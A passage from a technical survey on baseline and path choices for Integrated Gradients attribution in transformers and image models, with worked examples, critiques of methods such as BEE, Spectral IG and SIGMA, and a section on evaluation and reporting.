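where x⁽¹⁾ to x⁽ⁿ⁾ are random draws from the dataset. For each baseline, the IG scores sum to F(x) − F(x⁽ᵏ⁾). The averaged scores therefore sum to the output at the input minus the average output at the baselines.

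Take F = x₁x₂ − x₃ at the input (2, 1, 1) again, with the two baselines used earlier:

| Feature | IG from (0, 0, 0) | IG from (1, 0, 2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | +1 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| x₂ | +1 | +1.5 | +1.25 |
| x₃ | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The outputs at the baselines are 0 and −2, which average −1. The output at the input is 1, so the difference is 2, as expected.

The average score for x₃ is zero because its scores with the two baselines cancel. F depends on x₃ only through the term −x₃, so the average score is the average baseline value of x₃ minus its input value, and both are 1. The zero therefore means that x₃ matches its baseline average, not that it has no effect on the output. Reporting the share of baselines that gave x₃ a positive score, here one half, would distinguish these two cases.

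In other cases, averaging attributions across baselines removes a blind spot. For the edge detector x₂(1 − x₁), the white pixel got all the credit with a black baseline, and the black pixel got all of it with a white baseline. Averaging these attributions gives each pixel 0.5, whereas averaging the two images into a single grey baseline gave each pixel only 0.375.

With 100 baselines and 50 steps each, the calculation takes 5,000 gradients per input. Because IG is itself an average over α, one can instead draw a new baseline and a new random α for every gradient, so that 500 gradients cover 500 baselines. The result is noisier, and the scores may not add up to the correct total because of sampling error as well as integration error.

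Averaging over baselines still requires someone to pick the dataset they come from. In the hiring example, being male got 0.05 or 0.375 of the credit, depending on the pool of applicants.

### Giving some baselines more weight

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Integrated Gradients for Feature Attribution*, object that Expected Gradients treats all baselines as equally suitable for an input. They use a masking test to set the weights:

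1. For each baseline, compute the IG scores and rank the features.
2. Find how many of the top features one must mask to bring the model's output down to a chosen fraction of its original value.
3. Make the baseline's weight inversely proportional to that number.

A baseline whose ranking requires masking 100 pixels gets twice the weight of one that requires masking 200. In the printed pseudocode, the search masks more features when the output is already too low, which looks like a mistake. The weighted scores sum to F(x) minus the weighted average of the baseline outputs.

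Tran and colleagues report improvements of 10–35% over Expected Gradients, using 5 to 10 baselines per image. But they judged the scores with a deletion test, which tracks how fast the model's confidence drops as the top-ranked pixels are removed. They had set the weights with a nearly identical masking test, so some improvement was likely even if the scores didn't describe the model better. They also prove that weighting makes the scores more stable, but the proof assumes that each weight is inversely proportional to the variance of that baseline's scores, which the masking test doesn't guarantee.

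The weights can also determine a feature's sign. In the example above, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give x₃ a score of −0.5, and swapping them gives it +0.5. Since every input gets its own weights, the same feature value could score positive in one input and negative in another only because different baselines had the larger weights.

### Searching for the baseline that scores best

BEE (Baseline Exploration-Exploitation), a method by Barkan and colleagues, chooses the baseline by the quality of the explanation it produces. It uses five types of baseline: a constant value, a blurred copy of the input, uniform noise, noise centred on the input, and training examples. The user picks a metric for judging heatmaps. During training on 5,000 images, BEE tries different baselines, scores the resulting heatmaps and learns which types do well for which images. For a new image, it draws eight baselines,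 makes a heatmap from each and keeps the heatmap with the best score.

BEE beat every method it was compared with on all eight metrics, but better baselines explain only part of its lead over IG. On an insertion test, which adds pixels in order of importance and tracks the model's confidence, IG scored 39.9 on the image classifier ResNet-101 and BEE scored 51.2. A related method scored 48.0 with one fixed baseline; like BEE, it uses the network's internal layers instead of working only on pixels.

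Barkan and colleagues also counted how often each type of baseline produced the best heatmap for ResNet-101. Two of the metrics give quite different answers:

| Baseline | Best on insertion | Best on deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Noise centred on the input | 41% | 19% |
| Uniform noise | 26% | 51% |
| Blurred copy | 9% | 24% |
| Constant value | 13% | 4% |
| Training examples | 11% | 2% |

Both columns use the same model and differ only in the metric, so it is unclear whether a heatmap tuned in this way explains the model or the metric.

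The chosen heatmap at least partly reflects the metric used to choose it. Keeping the best of eight heatmaps raises the score even if they differ only by chance, so it is unfair to compare BEE with methods that get one attempt. Barkan and colleagues ran a control that drew equally from all five baseline types and also kept the best heatmap. BEE did better with the same number of draws, so learning which baselines to draw improves the score. But BEE learns which baselines score well on the chosen metric. A more convincing test would select the baseline with one metric and judge the heatmap with a very different one.

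Tuning is reasonable when the metric measures exactly what the user wants to know, such as which pixels to restore first to make the model confident again. It is harder to defend for signed scores, because a search that improves the ranking of features also changes what the input is compared with, which can change the features' signs.

### Baselines with a neutral prediction

One can also define "no information" by the model's output. Hanxiao Tan argued in 2023 that a baseline should maximize the entropy of the model's output, so that every class gets the same probability. With two classes, the logit margin at such a baseline is 0, so this is a stricter version of the advice to choose a baseline with an output near zero.

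A neutral prediction doesn't settle which baseline to use. If F = x₁x₂ − x₃ is a logit margin, these three baselines are all neutral:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Score of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The scores sum to 1 each time, but x₃ gets −1, 0 or +1 depending on the baseline, so we need a second rule for choosing among neutral baselines. The one closest to the input may be a poor choice, because a tiny, meaningless change to an image can make a classifier undecided. It may be safer to average over real inputs on which the model is undecided. The model's outputs on these inputs are close to 0, so the scores still add up to roughly F(x), and both ends of every path are real inputs.

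### Paths through real words

For any path γ(α) from the baseline to the input, the score of feature i is

∫₀¹ [∂F(γ(α)) / ∂γᵢ] × γᵢ′(α) dα,

where γᵢ′(α) is the speed at which the feature moves at that point. On IG's straight line, each feature's speed is constant and equals its displacement. A new path still affects only how the features share the total.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replace the straight line with a path that stays closer to the embeddings of real words. The path starts at the actual word and works back towards the baseline, which is the padding token:

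1. Look up the words whose embeddings are closest to the current word, and choose one of them as an anchor.
2. Some coordinates of the anchor may lie outside the range between the actual word and the baseline. Move these back inside the range, so that no coordinate ever reverses direction.
3. Use the adjusted embedding as the next point on the path, and repeat from the anchor.

They tested this on three transformers (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) and three sets of film reviews, and their method did better than IG in eight of the nine combinations. With DistilBERT on SST-2, for example, removing the top fifth of the words lowered the probability of the predicted class by an average of 0.25 with IG's ranking and 0.31 with theirs.

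It is less clear that the improvement comes from staying near related words. Sanyal and Ren also tried anchors drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. With DistilBERT, these random anchors gave about 90% of the improvement over IG on IMDb reviews and 65% on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, measured by the drop in log-probability when padding replaced the top words. Distance from real words didn't reliably predict performance either. Its correlation with the same measure ranged from −0.68 to 1.00 across the nine combinations, where a positive value means that paths closer to words did better.

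The new path also makes completeness harder to check. In IG, more steps give a more accurate integral along the same line, but here they produce a different and longer path, and the convergence gap grew as Sanyal and Ren added them. They solved this by keeping the path and inserting midpoints between its points. Three rounds of this reduced the gap from 4.9% to 1.9%, but the drop in log-probability also shrank, from 1.26 to 1.18, so the more accurate integral did a little worse on the test.

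*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* tries to keep the path close to the straight line by placing evenly spaced points on that line and then moving each one towards a nearby word. On BERT and DistilBERT, it beat both IG and the older word-to-word method on most measures. But it also replaced the padding baseline with [MASK] and didn't test plain IG with [MASK], so the improvement could come from the path, the baseline or both.

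Its median convergence gaps were between 15% and 31%, far above the 5% maximum that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. The paper measured gaps of 30% to 110% for the older method. One of these figures, 33%, seems to be for a setting in which Sanyal and Ren reported 3.7%, since the two papers' log-probability results match to three decimals. The papers probably calculate the percentage differently. In any case, a gap of 15% or more is large enough to put the sign of a low-scoring word in doubt.

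These paths move every word at once, so the intermediate words may not form a sensible sentence. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* argues that they can also form a sentence with a different meaning. Its method moves one word at a time from [MASK] to its actual embedding and keeps the others unchanged. Apart from a final rescaling, this amounts to ablation, as in the Steerling-8B example.

*Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (2026), a method for image classifiers, has a step-size setting that ranges from moving one feature at a time to moving all of them together. A step size of one gives a Shapley method that switches features individually, and a step size equal to the number of features gives IG.

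### From coarse structure to fine detail

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, propose a path on which the main shapes in an image appear before the details. They treat the difference between the input and the baseline as a matrix and apply singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum of simple patterns ordered by size:

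x − x′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

The path adds the largest patterns first. An overlap setting, ω, controls how strictly the path keeps to this order. Near 0, it adds the patterns almost one at a time, and at 1 they all grow together, which is ordinary IG. Kim and colleagues use 0.4 for images.

They judge the result by the difference between an insertion score and a deletion score (higher is better). For the classifier ResNet-18 on ImageNet photographs, their method scored 0.342 and IG scored 0.159, and the extra computation added only 16% to the running time. However, both methods used a black baseline. In a smaller test on 500 images, Kim and colleagues varied the baseline too:

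| Baseline | IG | Spectral IG |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.156 | 0.345 |
| Average colour | 0.272 | 0.325 |
| Blurred copy | 0.304 | 0.314 |

With a blurred baseline, the straight path does almost as well as the new path. Most of the new path's advantage in the main comparison may therefore come from the poor baseline used for IG.

For text, the matrix has one row per token and one column per embedding coordinate. Kim and colleagues ran a pilot on 500 examples per dataset, with these results:

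| Model and reviews | Gradient × input | IG | Spectral IG, ω = 0.1 | Spectral IG, ω = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 0.238 | 0.272 | 0.214 | 0.271 |
| BERT-base, SST-2 | 0.238 | 0.268 | 0.225 | 0.269 |
| BERT-base, IMDb | 0.215 | 0.228 | 0.159 | 0.223 |
| BERT-large, IMDb | 0.195 | 0.162 | 0.175 | 0.164 |

The strict order did worse than IG in three of the four cases. In the fourth, gradient × input beat both. Kim and colleagues conclude that the order of the patterns has no general meaning in a matrix of word embeddings, and recommend the method mainly for images.

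This path also causes a problem for signed attributions, because a feature can leave its baseline value and then return to it. Suppose the baseline is all zeros and the input is a 2 × 2 image with 2 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row. The largest pattern puts about 0.35 in the bottom-right pixel, and the second pattern removes it. If the model's output is the product of the two right-hand pixels, adding the patterns strictly in order gives the bottom-right pixel a score of −0.18, even though that pixel is 0 in both the baseline and the input, and raising it never lowers the output at any point on the path. IG gives it a score of zero. The new scores still satisfy completeness, but they violate non-decreasing positivity, the axiom that Lundstrom and colleagues added to rule out negative scores like this.

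### Paths that follow the prediction

In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) build a path using a neutral prediction, which gives all classes equal probability. They first plan how the model's probabilities should change from the actual prediction to the neutral one. They take the square root of each probability, which places every prediction on a sphere, and follow the shortest route along its surface. With two classes and a starting probability of 99%, the halfway point is about 82%.

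They then change the image in small steps so that the model's actual prediction roughly follows the plan. The scores come from the gradients of the predicted class's logit along the way. They add up to the difference between the logit at the input and the logit at the final image, whether or not the prediction there is neutral. The final image is effectively a baseline, and its content depends on the input, the model and the method's settings. Limiting the size of each step usually made the sum more accurate but left the final prediction further from neutral.

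In a comparison with ten other methods, FRInGe did best on five of six image classifiers in a test of whether the size of the attribution scores matches the change in the model's confidence as pixels are restored. On ResNet-18, it scored 0.597 and IG scored 0.443. On plain insertion and deletion tests, a method whose path gradually removes blur from the image did best. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest this may be because the tests also used blur.

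FRInGe relies on smoothing between neighbouring pixels to avoid speckled changes to the image. The species in a gut sample have no neighbours in this sense, and neighbouring words don't normally have similar embeddings, so a version for gut samples or text would need a different constraint.

In *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, Henry, Ruget and colleagues describe SIGMA, a method that doesn't require the user to choose a baseline. It starts at the input, tries random changes to all pixels and moves in directions that lower the model's confidence, until the confidence drops below 1%. The final images are still recognisable to people. In one example, the model classified noisy pictures of a goldfish as sharks or a turtle. SIGMA's scores therefore explain why the model was more confident in the original than in a noisy copy that it misclassifies.

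The signs of these scores also have a different meaning. IG multiplies each gradient by the feature's displacement. At each step k, SIGMA instead gives feature i the score

gᵢ × (drop in confidence) / (sum of all gradients),

where gᵢ is the feature's gradient. The scores add up to the drop in confidence because of this rescaling, no matter which pixels moved. Suppose that two pixels have gradients of 2 and −1, and that a change in the first pixel alone lowers the confidence by 0.5. The formula gives them +1 and −0.5, although the second pixel never changed. With gradients of 1 and −2, the sum is negative and both signs flip: the scores become −0.5 and +1. If the gradients nearly cancel, the scores become very large. SIGMA heatmaps may still highlight useful regions, but one shouldn't interpret a negative score as evidence against the class.

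On three convolutional classifiers, SIGMA scored 0.01 to 0.07 higher than IG on a test that restores pixels in order of importance. On lung scans, SIGMA's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the area radiologists had marked in 58% of cases, compared with 94% for IG.

### How much of this applies to transformers?

Most of these methods come from work on convolutional networks, which are image models without attention:

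| Method | Convolutional networks tested | Transformers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted baselines | 5 | None |
| BEE | 3 | 2 vision transformers |
| Word-to-word paths | None | BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa |
| Uniform word-to-word paths | None | BERT, DistilBERT |
| Spectral IG | 3 | DistilBERT and two sizes of BERT, in a pilot |
| FRInGe | 6 | None |
| SIGMA | 3 | 1 vision transformer |

The results on vision transformers offer limited support for these alternatives to IG. On the one vision transformer SIGMA was tested on, it scored 0.75 and IG scored 0.76. BEE did well on both of the vision transformers it was tested on, but for these models it varies the attention matrices instead of the input embeddings, so the results are little evidence about baselines for tokens. On text transformers, only the word-to-word paths have clearly beaten IG, and they did so on the ranking of words, not on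 the signs of the attributions.

For now, the case for averaging over sensible baselines is stronger than for adopting a new path. Averaging keeps the meaning of each comparison clear, and the user can inspect the separate scores when they disagree. A curved path changes how credit is divided among interacting features, often for reasons that have more to do with images than with the user's question.

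### Drawing values for a fused token

Expected Gradients would fit the gut model well, although Nelson's experiments didn't include it. Each baseline would keep the species vectors fixed and take its abundances from a real sample. For reference sample k, the baseline token is S + A⁽ᵏ⁾, where A⁽ᵏ⁾ is the vector for that species' abundance in the sample. The displacement is A − A⁽ᵏ⁾, so identity still scores zero, as with the source-derived baseline. Every sample has the same species tokens, so each token has a clear counterpart in the reference sample. Text is harder to match, because another review may have a different length, and its fifth word doesn't correspond to the fifth word of this one in any particular way.

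The main benefit is that absent species can get a score, unlike with the zero-abundance baseline. The earlier disease margin was F = 2 − 3p + q, where p marks a protective species and q a harmful one. If the reference is four healthy people, three with the protective species and none with the harmful one, their average margin is −0.25.

| Patient | Margin | Score of protective species | Score of harmful species | Sum |
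|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither species | 2 | +2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Harmful species only | 3 | +2.25 | +1 | 3.25 |

The absence of the protective species scored +3 when the baseline was a single person who had it. It scores less with four healthy people as baselines because one of them also lacks the species.

It is better to draw whole samples than a separate abundance for each species. Gut species tend to occur together or exclude one another, so drawing their abundances independently would create communities that no person has. The reference people should also come from the same studies as the patients where possible, because otherwise the scores will partly reflect differences between laboratories.

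Only the ends of each path are realistic, since the points between two samples are still blends. A positive score now means that the species' abundance raised the margin compared with healthy people, which can happen when there is too much of the species or too little.

The same approach works for tabular data in FT-Transformer, where the baselines keep each column's fixed vector and take their values from other rows. It is especially convenient for categorical columns such as occupation, because every baseline is a real occupation and nobody has to choose one as the reference.

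## How can one tell whether a baseline is a good one?

A baseline can be unsuitable because the user isn't interested in the comparison it provides, or because the model behaves erratically at the baseline or between it and the input. Only the user, not a benchmark, can judge the comparison. For example, someone who wants to know how a patient differs from healthy people needs healthy people as the baseline. Tests can help assess the model's behaviour, but each measures something narrower than the quality of the baseline.

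### The convergence gap

Completeness holds for every baseline, so a small convergence gap shows only that the software computed the integral accurately. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, nevertheless propose this gap, which they call attribution error, as the proper way to judge an explanation. They tested it on DETR, a model that finds objects in photographs by passing image features through a transformer. With a black image as the baseline, they applied IG separately to the features entering the transformer and to those leaving its encoder. They used 256 steps, or 2,000 for photographs where the gap exceeded half the change in output.

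| Output explained | Error of gradient × features | Error of IG before the transformer | Error of IG after the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probability | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Class logit | 15.8 | 2.7 | 0.5 |

An error of 0.27 is large for a probability, which can change by at most 1. The measure is useful here because it shows that the integral through the whole transformer needs more steps or better-placed ones.

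Attribution error doesn't distinguish good explanations from bad ones, though. In the example F = x₁x₂ − x₃, the output rises by 1 between the baseline and the input. Giving each feature a third of that rise produces an attribution error of zero, but it credits x₃ with raising the output when x₃ lowers it. Attribution error can't be used to rank baselines either, because using an input as its own baseline gives zero error even though every feature scores zero.

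Cui and Fan write that the baseline "can be chosen arbitrarily", as long as one reads the scores as explaining the difference from it. They also reject the advice to look for a baseline with an output near zero, because DETR still outputs boxes and class scores for a black image, and an input that brings all of these to zero is nearly impossible to find. Both points are fair, but they don't settle which difference is worth explaining.

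### Removing tokens

Removal tests change the input and check whether the output responds as the scores predict. The sign test by Liu and colleagues was one of these. More often, researchers test only the ranking. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, name comprehensiveness and sufficiency as the most common measures. If p is the model's probability for its original prediction and R is the set of highest-ranked tokens, then

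comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without R)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(R alone).

Suppose a classifier is 95% confident that "A superb, moving film" is a positive review. Removing "superb" and "moving" lowers its confidence to 60%, so comprehensiveness is 0.35. Keeping only those two words lowers it to 93%, so sufficiency is 0.02. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The test can still be misleading when words are redundant. If either adjective alone keeps the confidence at 94%, removing just one of them makes it look unimportant.

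Neither measure tests signs unless one removes positive and negative tokens separately. *GrAInS* does this for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It explains the log-probability of a true answer minus that of a false one. Removing the tokens with the most negative IG scores raised this difference substantially, and removing the most positive ones lowered it. This is evidence that the signs can be right in language models, at least for small groups of tokens with extreme scores.

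#### Unfamiliar inputs

A removal test needs something to put in place of the removed token, and the model may never have met the result. Madsen and colleagues argue that when the replacement is a zero vector, a random token or an arbitrary mask, the change in output reflects how the model extrapolates, and not what the token contributed. They require two things of a faithful attribution:

- Agreement: the scores predict the effect of a change to the input, within a stated tolerance.
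- Validity: training prepared the model for inputs changed in that way.

Completeness guarantees that IG's attributions sum to the change in the model's output when every feature is reset to the baseline at once. For smaller changes, one has to measure how well the attributions match the change in output. Whether a baseline is valid depends on the model. Steerling-8B was trained on texts with masked words, and the gut model on samples with missing species, but a standard language model has no comparable training on zero vectors.

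Another approach, Remove and Retrain, removes the top-ranked features from the training data and trains a new model on what is left. The altered inputs then resemble the data the new model was trained on. However, the new model may rely on features that the original one ignored, so this is no longer quite a test of the original model.

#### Tests that favour their own baseline

A removal test also favours attributions whose baseline matches the value the test substitutes for removed features. Consider F = x₁ + x₂ at the input (3, 2), with baselines (0, 0) and (2, 0). The test removes the feature with the higher attribution and measures how far the output falls.

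| Baseline for IG | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Fall when the test uses (0, 0) | Fall when the test uses (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each baseline does best on the test that replaces tokens with its own values. Both sets of scores are correct, so the result only reflects the choice of baseline that the test was meant to judge. The positive result for signs in *GrAInS* may be partly due to this effect, because the method elsewhere replaces tokens with the IG baseline. The mixed results in *Jacobian Scopes*, which changed the baseline and the replacement value together, are hard to interpret for the same reason.

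To compare baselines fairly, one can test each with several replacement values, including at least one that none of the baselines uses, such as words drawn from other texts. A baseline that does well only when the test uses its own value has not been shown to be better than the others. Using the same value for the baseline and the test is harmless when that replacement is exactly the change the user cares about. In the gut model, it makes sense to ask what would happen if a species were absent, so zero abundance is the right value for both.

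Cui and Fan object to all removal tests. In their example, a couple has a child. Without the man there would be no child, so the test gives him all the credit. The same reasoning gives the woman all the credit too. Removal effects therefore can't serve as shares of a total, as the ablation scores for x₁x₂ − x₃ already showed. Each effect is still correct, because the child would not exist if either parent were missing.

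### Planted evidence

Researchers can avoid altering the input during the test if they already know which tokens the model relies on. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* arranged this by planting the evidence. It invented tokens that appear in no real text, inserted them into copies of film reviews and Wikipedia comments, and labelled each copy according to a fixed rule:

- In the single-token rule, one of two invented tokens determines the label.
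- In the context rule, the same tokens determine the label only if another invented token is also present.
- In the order rule, both tokens are present and whichever comes first determines the label.

The paper added enough of these examples to enlarge each dataset by 20% and trained BERT on the result. These models classified at least 99.7% of new planted examples correctly. Models trained only on the original data got 50%, which is chance, so the planted tokens must have been decisive. The test counts how many of the top-ranked tokens in an attribution are planted ones.

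Averaged over three datasets and three rules, IG with 1,000 steps filled the following shares of the top places correctly:

| Baseline | Explaining the logit | Explaining the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vectors | 44% | 44% |
| [PAD] | 36% | 27% |
| [MASK] | 65% | 46% |

The baseline made a large difference, and with two of the three baselines, so did the choice of output. Using 100 steps instead of 1,000 rarely mattered. In an older recurrent network, by contrast, IG on the logit averaged between 82% and 88% with all three kinds of baseline tested in the paper.

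With zero vectors as the baseline, IG and gradient × input gave the same results for BERT to two decimal places in all nine combinations. Layer normalisation would explain this if the software scaled the whole vector that BERT normalises. When that vector is scaled by α, the gradient would be 1/α times the gradient at the input. Averaging these gradients would multiply all the gradient × input scores by the same constant, so both methods would produce the same ranking however many steps one takes.

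The length of the plain gradient vector scored 98%, far better than any version of IG, and the paper recommends it for finding simple shortcuts in BERT. But the comparison is uneven, because the length is unsigned and the IG scores were signed sums. Averaging the gradient's coordinates instead of taking the vector's length lowered the result to 42%, so IG with unsigned scores might also have done better.

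A signed method can score lower on the test for a correct attribution. Under the order rule, a token that favours one class when it comes first may still push slightly towards that class when it comes second. Its correct score for the predicted class is then negative, but the test counts the attribution as right only if the token ranks near the top. The single-token rule does not have this ambiguity, and under it IG with [MASK] and logits found the planted token in 71%, 99% and 69% of cases on the three datasets.

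These results come from one training run per model, and BERT is small and old by current standards. The approach still applies to newer models. The 2024 backdoor benchmark, for example, uses a hidden trigger as the planted evidence. A better test of signed scores would plant evidence for both classes. In the gut model, one could add one artificial species to samples labelled as diseased and another to samples labelled as healthy, then check that the first scores positive and the second negative. Leaving a species out of one group would also test whether a baseline can reveal when a species' absence is evidence.

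### Putting the scores to use

Some recent work judges attributions by how much they help with another task. *GrAInS* uses them to steer language models, changing a model's internal vectors so that it gives better answers. For each of 50 examples, it finds the tokens that most favour the good answer and those that most favour the bad one. It replaces each group with baseline values and records how the vectors change. It combines these changes into one direction per layer, which it adds to the vectors whenever the model answers a question.

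The paper repeated this with other ways of choosing the tokens. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B in per cent on tests of truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity (Toxigen) and faithfulness to a given text (FaithEval):

| How the tokens were chosen | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.2 | 48.1 | 68.0 | 50.1 |
| At random | 38.5 | 52.7 | 67.3 | 52.8 |
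| Plain gradient | 41.7 | 55.3 | 69.1 | 55.4 |
| Gradient averaged over noisy inputs | 45.1 | 58.3 | 71.1 | 58.2 |
| IG | 47.4 | 60.9 | 70.9 | 59.8 |

IG has the best average, although the noisy gradient is slightly ahead on FaithEval. But the comparison covers only one language model, so it doesn't support the paper's claim about vision-language models. It also uses five integration steps, far fewer than accurate scores usually need. Steering evidently requires only a rough idea of which tokens matter most, so good steering results are weak evidence that the individual scores are accurate. The comparison uses the same baseline throughout, so it can't show which baseline is best.

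Nourbakhsh and colleagues got a less favourable result for IG in translation. They took a trained translation model, the teacher, and computed how much each source word contributed to each translated word. They then trained a new model, the student, on 220,000 sentence pairs and inserted these attributions into its attention. Better translations by the student indicate more useful attributions. The table shows translation quality into English in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation (higher is better). The attributions came from Marian-MT, the smaller of two teachers, and the student multiplied its attention scores by them.

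| Scores given to the student | From German | From French | From Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 33.5 | 48.1 |
| Gradient × input | 33.7 | 37.6 | 54.1 |
| IG | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 |

Value Zeroing sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the vectors at other positions change. Like Expected Gradients, GradientSHAP averages over random baselines, but it also adds noise to the input. Its poor result is therefore stronger evidence against noisy averages than against using several baselines.

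The design favours attention in two ways. The student receives the scores through its attention mechanism, where scores that already look like attention weights fit best. The student also receives them at test time, computed from the correct translation, so a method can do well if its scores reveal that translation. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also found that students did better with scores that another transformer could easily learn to reproduce, so the better results may reflect how easy the scores are to learn rather than how accurate they are.

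The study provides no evidence about the signs of IG scores, because it reduced each token's vector of scores to its length, which discards the signs. Averaging the coordinates keeps the sign but gave worse translations. A user who needs signed evidence can't conclude from this study that attention is the better choice.

### What the scores cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some questions can't be answered with IG, whichever ordinary baseline is used. Their main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including IG, Expected Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

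The theorem is about predicting what a model does when one feature changes within some range around its actual value. Three models with a single feature, each with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0, show the difficulty.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | IG score | Effect of raising x slightly above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | +1 | Output rises |
| x up to 1.5, then 3 − x | 0 | 1 | +1 | Output falls |
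| 3 − 2.5x up to 1, then x/2 | 3 | 1 | −2 | Output rises |

The first two models have the same score but respond in opposite ways. The first and third are identical near the input but have scores of opposite sign because they differ far from it. Dividing the scores by the displacement doesn't help, since the first two models also have the same path-averaged gradient.

Now suppose someone uses a rule to decide from the scores whether the output rises or falls with a feature. Let a be the rule's lowest probability of being right on any model that rises, and b its lowest probability on any model that falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

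a + b ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and always answering "rises" achieves 1 + 0 = 1. In the theorem, "no better than random guessing" means that this sum is no higher than 1. The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every model in a large class, so it doesn't imply that the answers are wrong half the time for the models people train.

The theorem applies when the class of models is rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks are, and the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Even a realistic baseline can lie outside that range, since a healthy person's gut sample can be as far from the patient's as an empty sample is. The result extends to groups of features, such as all the coordinates of a token.

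Average performance can also be poor. For a family of simple curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, Bilodeau and colleagues show that the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope in 25% to 50% of cases, given a suitable baseline distribution. They also trained networks, none of them transformers, on eight standard datasets and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. IG and SHAP predicted whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output about as well as random guessing. Plain gradients sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

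Several questions remain answerable:

- In a linear model, the score divided by the displacement is the feature's coefficient, which gives the effect of any change.
- For a small enough change, the ordinary gradient at the input gives the right answer.
- For a larger change, one can make the change and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeated runs of this kind once the user has defined the question precisely.

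Features that carry nearly the same information cause a separate problem. For example, if two gut species always occur together, one trained model may rely on the first and an equally accurate one on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a ranking of all the features then can't be both faithful to each model and stable across them. A feature's score may therefore change after retraining even with an ideal baseline. Comparing several trained models shows whether an unstable result comes from the baseline or from the training.

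### What to report

Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and their reporting checklist has ten items. For IG on a transformer, a shorter list covers the choices that most affect the scores:

- The output explained, such as the disease logit minus the healthy logit.
- The baseline, including which parts of a fused token stay fixed, and the model's output there.
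- The path, including which vectors move in a straight line and whether all tokens move together.
- The number of steps and the rule for placing them.
- The convergence gap, as a percentage of the change in output, with its typical and largest values.
- The signs under a second reasonable baseline, with the share of large scores that change sign and the names of the features concerned.
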